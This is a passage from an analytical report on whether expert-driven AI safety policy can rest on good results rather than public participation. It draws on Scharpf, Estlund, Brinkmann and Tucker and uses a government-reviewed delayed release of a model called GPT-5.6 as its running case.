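# Input and Output Legitimacy in Expert-Driven AI Safety Policy

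## What input and output legitimacy mean, and what counts as expert-driven AI safety policy

Input legitimacy and output legitimacy are two ways of justifying political power. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished a government's responsiveness to what citizens want (input) from its success in solving the problems they share (output). AI safety policy consists of the rules and decisions by which governments try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Unelected specialists shape much of this policy and the public takes little part, so its defenders tend to justify it by its results, above all the harm it averts.

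### A restricted model

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced a new family of models, GPT-5.6, but released it only to a small group of partners whose names the US government knew. The government, worried about cyberattacks, had asked for this limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI maintained that Sol, the strongest of the models, stayed below the company's own threshold for critical cyber risk. It reported that in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. The company conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model. It also named groups that the delay would harm, including developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

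About 20 customers had approval at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). General release came thirteen days later, on 9 July. The review ran through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a technical office in the US Commerce Department, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026). The commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director also took part.

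Politicians and specialists both took part in this decision, which makes it hard to say whose authority it rested on. Suppose, more simply, that CAISI's staff had recommended the limit by themselves, that the government had followed them as a matter of course, and that no disaster came afterwards. OpenAI would have lost two weeks of sales, and a hospital's security team would have gone two weeks without a tool that might have found holes in its systems. The staff could defend their right to impose these losses by pointing to their competence, or to a law that gave them the task. They could also say that they prevented an attack, although nobody saw one coming and nobody can show that it would have happened.

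### The right to be obeyed and the belief in it

An institution or rule has normative legitimacy if it really has the right to be obeyed or accepted, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls the second sense descriptive and traces it to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate when its subjects had a certain faith in it. Weber wanted to explain why some political orders last, and for that purpose the belief was enough. A poll can measure perceived legitimacy but can't show that the belief is justified, because people may trust an agency that has done nothing to deserve it.

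Philosophers disagree about what normative legitimacy involves. John Rawls saw it primarily as a justification for coercion, while Joseph Raz thought that a legitimate authority has a right to rule and that its commands create duties. The difference matters little for a ban on releasing a model, because such a ban involves both coercion and a claim to obedience.

More importantly, being legitimate differs from being right. Rawls allowed that institutions can be both legitimate and unjust. Philip Pettit holds that a state can impose a just social order and still lack legitimacy because it imposes that order in the wrong way. In the simplified case, CAISI's staff might be entitled to withhold a model that later proves harmless, or might correctly judge a model dangerous without being entitled to withhold it. People have a reason to listen to someone who knows more than they do, but showing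 that they also have a reason to obey requires a further argument.

### By the people and for the people

Scharpf built his distinction on Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, with its government "of the people, by the people, for the people". In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) asked why that formula should give anyone a moral duty to obey, and found two separate answers in it. Under government by the people, binding decisions come from the authentic preferences of those they bind, who then obey laws of their own making. Under government for the people, decisions serve the common interest, and people should obey because governments can deal with problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets or through voluntary cooperation. The danger that a new AI model will help criminals break into hospital computers is a fairly good example of such a problem,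 because no hospital can stop the release and a developer that holds back alone may lose its customers to one that does not.

Five years later, Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, defined both kinds of legitimacy more precisely, as resting on trust in institutional arrangements. Input legitimacy rests on trust that these arrangements keep government generally responsive to people's manifest preferences, and output legitimacy on trust that they produce policies that are generally effective solutions to common problems. Because of the word "generally", a decision does not become legitimate on this wording just because it turned out well. A badly designed agency would gain little legitimacy from a lucky guess, and an honest mistake need not destroy the legitimacy of a well-designed one.

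Schmidt (2010) points out in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* that the terms came from the systems theory of the political scientist David Easton. Easton called citizens' demands and support the input of a political system and the government's decisions and actions its output. Scharpf dates his own use of the distinction to 1970 and developed it largely by studying German and European government. Germany's constitution was full of veto points, with coalition cabinets, a federal chamber in which the opposition can block laws, an activist constitutional court and an independent central bank, and he thought this arrangement had made reform very difficult.

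In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) argued that legal and economic integration was weakening national governments' capacity to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy, while European institutions did not fully make up the loss. He also considered input-oriented arguments weak at the European level, so the European Union's legitimacy depended a good deal on whether it could deliver results.

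Scharpf observed that the German central bank's interest-rate policy could be legitimate in Germany and still affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised it. American restrictions on AI models raise much the same problem. In June 2026, AsiaOne reported, Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a presidential directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Those foreign users lost access because of a government that does not answer to them, so anyone who defends such a measure as government for the people needs to specify which people it is meant to serve.

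### Popularity, efficiency and the abuse of power

Output legitimacy depends on whether a policy solves common problems. It is easily confused with citizens' approval, which belongs to input legitimacy. The output-oriented tradition, which Scharpf traces from Aristotle and Montesquieu to the Federalist Papers, grew partly out of a fear of majorities and favoured courts, central banks and regulators that a majority cannot control. An unpopular limit on a dangerous AI model may therefore have more output legitimacy than a popular ban on a harmless one, because the limit may solve a serious common problem and the ban solves none.

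Efficiency is not enough for legitimacy either. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who saw the EU mainly as a regulator, argued that European regulation did not need input legitimacy because it raised general welfare without violating significant interests. Economists call such a change, in which someone gains and nobody loses, a Pareto improvement. Scharpf answered that actual regulation has losers. The liberalisation of monopoly services may have benefited consumers, but it also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs, and a large total gain does not justify the policy to the people who lost them. The means must also be acceptable to the community. *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse* (Scharpf 2013) describes output legitimacy as serving the common interest in accordance with the community's norms and values. A government that read every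 private conversation with a chatbot might catch misuse very efficiently and still violate those norms.

Scharpf's output criteria have a positive and a negative part. Governments should be able to solve collective problems, but there are things they must not be allowed to do while solving them. Defenders of expert rule are most likely to forget the negative part, which includes constitutional rights, independent courts and other checks that keep officials from using public power for themselves or their clients. The two parts conflict because every safeguard tends to create another party that can block a decision, and the more such parties there are, the less a government can do. For example, requiring an AI regulator to win an appeal before it holds back a model makes it harder for the regulator to favour its friends, but also slows its response to a fast-moving danger.

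Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objected to the limits on GPT-5.6, complaining that the administration was choosing company by company who got the newest model. AsiaOne quoted her as saying, "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint is partly a demand for democratic input, but favouritism in handing out access to a valuable product would also be an output failure in Scharpf's sense. Anyone who defends the limits by their results therefore has to answer her objection too, and cannot do so by pointing to cyberattacks that never happened. Scharpf did not think that good performance on one side could fully make up for a deficit on the other.

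Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added throughput legitimacy, which is justification by the quality of the decision process between citizens' demands and the resulting policy. She judges that process by its efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to organised civil society.

The American system for reviewing AI models did badly in its first months, at least on transparency. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

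### Why a heavier sacrifice needs a stronger argument

Scharpf argues that governments need legitimacy because they take resources and forbid actions, often against the interests or convictions of those affected. Governments can secure compliance by threats or rewards, but a state that had little else to rely on would be ineffective, or would have to "transform the liberal polity into a police state", as Scharpf put it in 2003. Liberal government depends on people complying with decisions they dislike, even when they could evade them at little risk. Shared beliefs about legitimacy give them a reason to comply, and so support what political scientists call losers' consent.

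If that is what legitimacy is for, a government needs more of it when it asks more of people. Policies that interfere significantly with life, liberty or property, or that offend deeply held convictions, require stronger arguments than policies that leave everyone better off. By 2013 Scharpf was arguing that the need for legitimacy rises with "the severity of the sacrifices imposed" and with the political prominence of the issue. He concluded that legitimacy is relational, meaning that the same institution may have enough for one measure and too little for another.

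Scharpf's evidence is the history of the EU. For decades hardly anyone complained of a democratic deficit, although European institutions looked nothing like a national democracy. He attributes this to their policies, which mostly opened markets and did not seem to affect interests that people felt strongly about. The dispute grew as the European agenda came to include environmental protection and workplace safety, and later security, employment and social policy. Scharpf offers this as a likely reading of one case and does not test it against others. Still, the history fits his claim better than the idea that the EU had lost a democratic quality it once had.

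A modest argument might be enough to justify the thirteen-day delay of GPT-5.6: the reviewers know the field, the delay is short, and elected officials can end it. The same argument would be far too weak to justify a permanent ban on models of that strength, because a ban could put companies out of business and deprive patients of medicines that researchers might have found with such a model. The harm also depends on more than the length of the delay, since two weeks that would merely inconvenience most programmers could be disastrous for someone defending a network against an attack during that time.

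Scharpf's reasoning has a gap, however, that matters more for AI than it did for European trade. He derives the growing need for justification from the problem of compliance, which depends on what people perceive, and people do not resist losses they don't know about. A patient who would have recovered with an undiscovered drug does not protest against the restriction that delayed its discovery, so a government that looked only at compliance would have little to explain. To cover such losses, the claim has to be read as a normative one, that a greater sacrifice requires a better reason whether or not the loser notices. This reading is compatible with Scharpf's 1998 description of legitimating arguments as those that establish a moral duty to obey. His argument from compliance does not prove the normative claim, though few people would want to deny it.

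### Advising, drafting and deciding

In this report, expert-driven policy means policy whose content comes mainly from unelected specialists. A restriction does not qualify merely because officials impose it in the name of safety. The action that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 is a doubtful case because specialists were among its loudest critics. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne.

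The weakest form of expert influence is advice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and informs ministers about the risks, but it depends on the developers' cooperation. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report, listed gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain such access and the lack of a power to order a stop.

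Experts have more influence when they draft the rules. Independent specialists led the working groups that wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of its commitments requires developers to say who within the company is responsible for managing the most serious risks. The wording was unclear enough to call for more expert work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment, separates the oversight of risk from its ownership, monitoring and assurance, and gives companies a detailed checklist. Both texts affect how a company organises itself, though few voters will read either.

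Expert-driven policy goes furthest when expert bodies make decisions themselves. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Although questioning a company is not yet a decision, the company will answer differently when the body asking can also impose penalties. Such bodies get their powers through delegation, in which elected bodies transfer a decision to an unelected one on certain terms.

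The review of GPT-5.6 does not fit clearly into any of these levels. The executive order behind the American framework describes developers' participation as voluntary, which would make CAISI's role close to advisory. But OpenAI kept its models from most customers until the government approved their release, and Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A developer that expects trouble if it refuses will treat a recommendation as a command. The burden of justification should depend on the power that officials and experts have over the developer in practice, however the executive order describes it. In this case, the cabinet officials who took part share that burden with the experts.

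## Whether good results can stand in for participation

Voters never asked CAISI's staff to hold back GPT-5.6. In the simplified version of the case, where the staff in effect decided alone, their best defence is an argument from results. Defenders of expert AI safety policy in general can use the same argument:

1. Advanced AI systems could cause grave harm.
2. Experts reduce that harm better than ordinary politics would.
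3. The reduction outweighs the costs of the policy.
4. Therefore the experts may impose the policy.

### A missing premise

The second and third premises can both be true of a policy that is worse than what ordinary politics would have produced. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone at once would cause $50 million in expected damage. The experts' limit prevents $25 million of this damage and costs $20 million, for a net benefit of $5 million. Congress would have ordered a shorter delay, preventing $20 million and costing $8 million, for a net benefit of $12 million. The experts' limit prevents more damage than Congress's delay would have, and more than the limit itself costs, but its net benefit is smaller. The comparison with ordinary politics therefore has to include the costs of each policy.

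Most objections to expert AI policy attack one of the premises. Sceptics of AI disaster forecasts doubt that the harm is grave or likely, and critics who find value judgements in technical work ask who decided what counts as grave. Others doubt that experts do better than politicians, pointing out that a year without a catastrophe proves little. People who lose from a policy tend to dispute that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the answer may depend on whether one counts the consequences that experts expected or those that followed. But someone who shares the doubts of Scharpf and the American philosopher David Estlund can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

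The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises. Suppose private security researchers, more accurate than anyone at CAISI, had reached the same view of GPT-5.6, broken into OpenAI's servers and blocked the release for thirteen days. The danger, the amount by which it was reduced and the lost sales would have been much the same, but hardly anyone would think the researchers had a right to do it. The argument also needs the premise that whoever can produce such results may impose the policy that produces them.

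The philosopher John Simmons similarly distinguishes justifying states in general from showing that a particular state is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in his view, states are justified if having one is morally better than having none, but a particular state can create a duty to obey only for people who have actually consented to it. Few if any governments meet that requirement, but someone who rejects it can still treat the two questions as separate. The results argument might show that a thirteen-day limit was good policy without settling whether CAISI's staff had the right to impose it.

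### Policies that leave nobody worse off

Substituting good results for participation is easiest to defend when a policy makes nobody worse off. Majone thought that European regulation met this condition, and he concluded, by Scharpf's account, that regulators needed protection from politicians, whose intervention would threaten the legitimacy that regulation gained from its results. This argument has some force, since a legislature can hardly improve a rule that really benefits everyone by trading parts of it away. Scharpf found losers in Majone's examples but conceded that much European regulation had broad support from governments and was at least tolerated by their publics.

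The limit on GPT-5.6 fails Majone's condition, because OpenAI lost sales and the hospital's security team went without a tool. A rule that obliged developers to tell hospitals about flaws in their software would come much closer to meeting it. A weaker condition would require only that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. But unless somebody actually pays the hospital, this only repeats the premise that the gains outweigh the losses. Few AI safety measures worth arguing about will leave everyone better off, so Majone's argument applies to few of them.

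John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that utilitarian theories of legitimacy will convince only those who stand to gain. Christopher Wellman replies by appealing to the duty to rescue people in need. He argues that a state may restrict someone's liberty because doing so benefits others. This is quite a good argument for asking a developer to wait thirteen days while officials check whether its model endangers hospitals. It gets weaker as the rescue demands more of the developer, since most people think the duty to rescue strangers has limits. Showing that a company must go out of business for their sake would take a much stronger argument. Wellman's argument also doesn't settle who may decide that a rescue is necessary.

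### Democracy as a means

In *Debate* (2003), the American philosopher Richard Arneson defends what he calls the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy. He argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because over time it has better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. This account allows policies that leave some people worse off, and it gives participation no independent weight. Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* says that Arneson and Steven Wall measure outcomes against an ideal egalitarian distribution, so political equality matters to them only as far as it brings that distribution closer. Their critics reply that an equal say in government is itself one of the most important kinds of equality, and that a theory about equality can't simply trade it for the others.

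Arneson's account supplies a bridging premise, though perhaps not one CAISI's staff would want. He judges a form of government by its record over time. This can explain why the private researchers had no right to break into OpenAI's servers, since a country that let everyone enforce their own forecasts would be dangerous. For the same reason, the staff couldn't base their right on one successful limit. They would have to show that a system in which they decide such matters works better over the years than one in which elected politicians do. Arneson agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic.

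An instrumental test doesn't automatically favour experts either. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that democracies prevent famines, which supports elected government on the basis of the harm it averts. Another argument uses the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

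The theorem is little help in judging whether GPT-5.6 might build a working browser attack, because few citizens could judge that and people who follow the same news don't judge independently. The political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument seems more relevant. She holds that groups with diverse perspectives can outperform less diverse ones, including groups of experts. Browser security specialists might well judge the attack correctly but overlook how the delay would affect a hospital. That would count against the premise that experts do better than ordinary politics, at least when the comparison includes such effects.

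### Permission to rule without a duty to obey

The philosopher Matthias Brinkmann defends instrumentalism in *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy* (2024). According to Oberdiek's (2025) review, the book's main thesis is that political power is morally permissible to the extent that it promotes justice effectively. On this view, consent, democracy and fair procedures are valuable as means to justice, but none of them justifies political power by itself.

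Justice in this theory involves more than a large total of benefits. In *An Abstract Theory of Justice*, Brinkmann starts from people's welfare and dignity and derives both aims to pursue and constraints that nobody should ever violate. He could therefore condemn a government that enforced its AI policy by torturing programmers, however many attacks it averted. He gives no definitive account of justice, except that it would be broadly liberal, and Oberdiek notes that he acknowledges this gap. The gap matters in practice because officials relying on the theory must know what justice requires before they can tell whether their policy promotes it.

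Brinkmann also accepts that there can be legitimacy without authority and without a duty to obey. CAISI's staff might therefore be permitted to hold GPT-5.6 back, even though OpenAI had no duty to comply merely because they ordered it to. OpenAI might well have a duty not to release a dangerous model, but that duty would come from the danger rather than the order. So even if the theory is correct, it probably gives the experts less than they hoped for, because it doesn't give them a right to be obeyed.

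Secrecy raises another problem for basing legitimacy on results. Peter objects that, under theories like Brinkmann's, a decision might be legitimate even though nobody is in a position to judge that it is. Brinkmann accepts this consequence in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*. He imagines Anthony, a conscript in a war that is just for reasons known only to his country's leaders, and admits that forcing Anthony to fight seems troubling. But injustice can also stay hidden. In another example, subtle discrimination drives a talented student out of an elite college, and everyone, including the student, concludes that he lacked talent. If injustice can make a government illegitimate, and people can't always detect injustice, then they can't always detect illegitimacy.

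Suppose that American intelligence agencies had secret evidence of a plan to attack hospitals with GPT-5.6. On Brinkmann's view, the limit might then have been legitimate even though no outsider could have known that it was. This seems right, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe that such evidence existed. A government without evidence could impose the same limit and also say nothing, and outsiders could not tell that its limit was illegitimate.

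### Results as a democratic value

Jens Steffek, a political scientist in Darmstadt who studies international organisations, disagrees with the accounts so far, which separate democracy from good results. In *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, Steffek (2015) argues that output legitimacy is democratic as well as a matter of effectiveness, because governing for the people means producing results that serve the public interest. An organisation's ability to do so depends on whether it can keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and make well-informed decisions, which may require some shelter from political pressure.

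Steffek's theory fits parts of the GPT-5.6 case well. OpenAI is a powerful company with much to gain from an early release, and on his account, shielding CAISI's staff from its lobbyists could make their decision more democratic. But Steffek also warns of technocratic paternalism, a risk when officials act on the interests they assume citizens have and never confront the interests citizens express. OpenAI had said the delay would hurt developers, businesses and network defenders. Unless CAISI's staff heard from these groups, the staff were guessing what the groups could do without.

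The theory also depends on an agreed idea of the public interest. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni (2003), in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the European Union*, make this point against Scharpf, who had written that Europeans expect their governments to prevent mass unemployment and extreme poverty and to share burdens fairly. They reply that hardly anyone disagrees with these goals until a government has to decide what counts as fair in a particular case. Scharpf could not avoid the problem by saying that he only wanted to restore governments' freedom to choose, because he approved of courts and central banks that limit this freedom for the sake of better consequences. Similarly, everyone wants AI systems to be safe, but a software company that needs the model now and a hospital that fears an attack may disagree about how much delay the public interest requires. Expertise in browser security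 does not settle which of them should give way.

If the public has to help define its own interest, good results cannot fully replace participation. Steffek could accept this, since he wants arrangements that allow a broad debate about the public interest when one is needed. His argument is a stronger case for protecting experts from lobbyists than for protecting them from the public.

### Experts in an elected system

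Scharpf wrote in 2003 that strength in either input or output legitimacy could not "fully substitute" for weakness in the other. He was describing what national democracies accept. They all treat both elections and effective government as relevant to legitimacy, but this does not prove that they are right to do so. The word "fully" also leaves room for partial substitution. A government might need a minimum of both responsiveness and effectiveness, and above those minimums be able to make up for less of one with more of the other. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni attribute to him the stronger position that a policy in the public interest is legitimate whatever the procedure. That would let results replace participation altogether, which his later wording rules out.

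Scharpf argues that independent central banks and regulators are consistent with his view, even though they make policy without standing for election. Legislation generally sets their purposes and the means they may use, and legislatures can reverse their decisions or end their independence if the conflict with political majorities lasts. They are free to pursue results because elected institutions keep final control. CAISI's position was much less settled in June 2026, when the review rested on an executive order and no framework had been published. On Scharpf's view, good results can't make up for having no terms of delegation at all, though how precise those terms have to be is a separate question.

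The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal and the political scientist Simon Hix replied to Majone and Moravcsik in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006). They argued that democracy requires open competition for office and over the direction of policy, and that the EU had too little of it. Experts can't simply look up what citizens want, because people partly work that out by hearing rival parties argue. And even if a ruler's policies happen to suit the public today, the public has no assurance that later ones will. An opposition has a reason to look for failures and propose alternatives, and voters can act on what it finds.

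Richard Bellamy, a British political theorist, questioned in *Democracy without Democracy?* (2010) whether the EU could have democratic outputs without the inputs that competing parties and majority rule provide. Equal consideration of citizens' interests is one of the results a democratic government should deliver, and in his view party competition and equal votes help deliver it. His argument challenges both the claim that experts do better than ordinary politics and the conclusion that good results can stand in for participation. If competition helps reveal errors and neglected interests, removing it is likely to make the results worse, or at least harder to assess.

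For GPT-5.6, an opposition party might have proposed releasing the model to hospitals at once and to everyone else a few days later. Somebody would then have had to explain why the government's plan was better. Without a rival proposal, people can compare the government's limit only with a full release, and almost any caution looks good by comparison. But Scharpf also notes that campaigns are a poor setting for finding out the truth, and that politicians competing for office may neglect policies they would otherwise pursue. A party could just as easily have promised to ban the model because that promise was popular. So the argument from competition supports keeping expert decisions open to challenge, but it doesn't show that Congress should vote on every model.

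### When people take performance for authority

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) finds a similar confusion in discussions of AI governance. He argues that standard accounts often treat good performance as evidence of authority, so that safety audits, benchmarks and risk scores become reasons for people to accept a system. People also want to know who set the rules and whether they can challenge a decision. His main example is social media. Platforms gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis of legitimacy because users questioned why a handful of companies should control what others could see. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, may have made those decisions more orderly, but it could not explain why Meta should have the power to make them.

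Abiri writes about perceived legitimacy, and mainly about the power of AI systems and the companies that make them, so his argument needs some adjustment before it applies to CAISI. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 stayed below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk and the reply that the model was still too dangerous to release are both claims about performance. Neither claim, even if correct, gives the hospital a reason why OpenAI or CAISI should make the final decision. Abiri recommends making rules in institutions that the public already recognises, giving reasons in familiar forms, and offering an impartial second look. A framework that the White House kept unpublished could hardly meet the first two recommendations.

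Following them would not prove that CAISI had the right to impose the limit, though. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which respondents in China saw government policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they took legal form, despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Orderly procedures can evidently make people accept a policy that the government may have had no right to impose. Abiri's argument is therefore best taken as a warning that good performance won't secure acceptance. Whether CAISI has the right to impose the limit remains an open question, as it did for the private researchers.

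### Knowing best and being in charge

Those researchers were correct about GPT-5.6, but Estlund would say that this did not put them in charge of it. He calls the inference from being correct to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists or college graduates more political power, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund grants that experts exist and that they know better, but he argues that some further principle has to connect their knowledge with a right to rule. The results argument leaves out this premise.

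Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares rulers with doctors. A patient has good reason to listen to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund instead requires that any justification for coercing people be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, but a mistaken view can still qualify. Even if the pope really had access to God's will, governments wouldn't be justified in coercing atheists based on Catholic doctrine.

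CAISI's staff might not pass this test, because a reasonable person who had read OpenAI's test results could doubt that the staff understood the danger better than the company did. That doubt would defeat a right to rule based on the staff's superior knowledge, even if the doubter was wrong and the limit prevented an attack.

Caplan disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), answering that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason for being boss than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's requirement came close to assuming the democracy it was meant to defend. Other critics add that reasonable people can also doubt voters' competence, so the requirement would rule out democracy along with every alternative. Estlund had conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too, and that there can be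 legitimate bosses. Estlund's best defence is that democracy need only claim to do better than chance, which is harder for a reasonable person to doubt than the claim that one particular group knows best.

In a reply to Estlund that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan describes the fallacy as treating expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power. His own principle is that people who are ignorant or incompetent about politics should not have power over others, which may justify excluding them from decisions. This avoids the fallacy because it only rules people out, but it does little to justify giving CAISI's staff power. Someone who knows nothing about browser attacks may be competent to judge how much delay a hospital can bear, and excluding the incompetent doesn't settle which of the remaining groups of experts should decide.

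Raz's theory of authority offers a more promising way to get from good results to legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that an authority is normally legitimate over people if they are likely to do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A hospital has reason to keep intruders out of its network. If its managers would do this better by following CAISI's instructions than by studying attacks themselves, CAISI has a claim to their obedience in that matter.

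*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's directives are useful only if working out what they require is easier than judging the problem oneself. In a society with many outlooks, citizens may have no reason to make a habit of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones. The managers might sensibly follow CAISI while a software company sensibly follows OpenAI's own security team, in which case neither body has authority over both. This objection is strongest against experts who want to govern generally, and weaker against a body with one narrow technical task and a public record that outsiders can check.

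Estlund's theory could also support such a body, by analogy with the jury. A properly conducted trial creates duties even when the verdict is wrong, so a jailer must not free a convict he privately believes to be innocent. Juries have this authority partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make them fairly good at finding the truth. A coin toss would be just as fair but would bind nobody. Estlund argues that in a society without criminal courts, it would be wrong to refuse consent to a jury system, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't release anyone from its authority. One could try to argue the same for a panel that reviewed dangerous AI models under public rules, heard the developer and the affected users, and gave its reasons. Results would still matter as evidence that the procedure tends to get things right. But reasonable people would also have to be able to accept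 the procedure in advance, and a run of successes for CAISI's staff could not by itself establish that they could.

An emergency might justify less participation. Peter and the political theorist Ross Mittiga have asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to people's lives is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act. On the public evidence, the GPT-5.6 limit would not have met these conditions. OpenAI's tests had found bugs and parts of an attack but not a complete one, and there is no sign that elected officials were unable to act, since members of the cabinet took part in the real case. If criminals were already using the model to shut down hospitals and Congress could not meet, CAISI's staff would have a much stronger claim to block access on their own authority, at least until Congress could take over.

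## How expert bodies get their authority over AI safety

Officials who hold back an AI model will usually point to a law, or to a minister who gave them the task, rather than claim the right to do so just because they know best. This avoids Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, since their authority comes from elected politicians and their expertise only explains why the politicians chose them. But the officials have to show exactly which powers the politicians gave them, and whether the politicians can still take those powers back.

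### How a legislature hands over a decision

Full delegation has five steps. Suppose Congress wants a board to deal with AI models that could help criminals attack hospitals. It passes a law that sets a goal, such as preventing the release of any model that would let an unskilled person shut down a hospital's network. The law also names the means the board may use, such as testing models before release and delaying a release for up to thirty days. The president appoints specialists to the board, and the Senate confirms them. Every year, a congressional committee questions them about their decisions. If Congress thinks the board delays too many models, it can change the law or abolish the board.

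Skipping a step causes trouble later. Without a stated goal, the committee can't tell whether the board has failed. If the law doesn't limit the means, a board that wants to protect hospitals may start reading their staff's emails. And if Congress can't abolish the board, voters who dislike its policy can't vote out anyone responsible for it.

Scharpf observes that elected politicians normally make policy in constitutional democracies, and that courts restrain them but aren't supposed to legislate. Central banks and regulators are an exception because the law explicitly lets them choose policies. He accepts this exception because elected politicians set its terms and can end it by ordinary legislation. On this account, Congress doesn't have to agree with every delay the board orders, but it must be able to legislate if it keeps disagreeing.

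The European Central Bank (ECB) doesn't fit this account well. European governments wrote its goal of price stability into a treaty, which they can change only unanimously and with the approval of every national parliament. Scharpf calls the ECB more insulated from elected politicians than any national central bank ever was, and he traces the legitimacy of such arrangements to the original agreement between elected governments. An old agreement seems a weaker basis than a law that today's majority could repeal. How hard it would be in practice to reverse a grant of authority also matters for an AI safety body.

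### Why central banks are independent

Defenders of expert rule often cite central banks, and the British one shows why. Under a 1998 law, the Bank of England sets interest rates to keep prices stable. The government defines price stability and publishes the target, currently 2 per cent inflation a year. The Office for National Statistics, which the Bank doesn't control, reports the actual rate every month. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter.

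The Bank's independence also addresses an incentive problem that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed in 1977. Suppose a government promises 2 per cent inflation, and unions and employers agree on wages accordingly. Just before an election, the government could cut interest rates and let inflation rise to 4 per cent. Because wages are already fixed, labour would become cheaper in real terms, so firms would hire more people and unemployment would fall for a while. But the next time, unions would expect 4 per cent inflation and demand higher wages, and the country would end up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. A central bank whose members don't stand for election has less reason to break the promise, and once people believe it, prices are easier to keep stable.

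### Tucker's tests for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned this reasoning into general tests for unelected bodies. Expertise alone is not enough to pass them, he argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. A better reason for insulating experts from politics is that they can commit to a goal that most people support but politicians would be tempted to abandon, provided the experts' professional reputation depends on reaching it.

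In his lecture slides *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) gives three conditions for delegating to experts at all. The public must have broadly settled what it wants, politicians must have trouble committing to it, and the experts must not have to make big choices about distribution or fundamental values. Taxes and social security therefore stay with politicians. The legislature should also set a clear goal after public debate, and people must be able to monitor whether the agency reaches it. He adds that a specific goal stops politicians from steering the agency through the people they appoint. Tucker's 2018 book, also titled *Unelected Power*, gives the full list of seven conditions, which he regards as necessary and sufficient, according to Money and Banking's *Making unelected power legitimate*.

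An agency that fails the tests may still be worth keeping if better terms would let it pass and so fix its legitimacy problem. If the task itself is unsuitable, for instance because it involves dividing up wealth, no redesign will help and politicians should take the task back. But Tucker also argues that politicians who keep a task that would pass the tests give up the better results that delegation could have brought.

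In *Tucker, Paul*, a review of Tucker's book, Baltensperger (2019) stresses that once the legislature has set up an agency, the agency must explain the principles behind its decisions. He adds that Tucker's approach leaves open what an agency should do when it could help contain a crisis only by going beyond its mandate. A board that could delay a model for thirty days would face this problem if the model was still dangerous when the thirty days ended.

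### How an AI safety board would do

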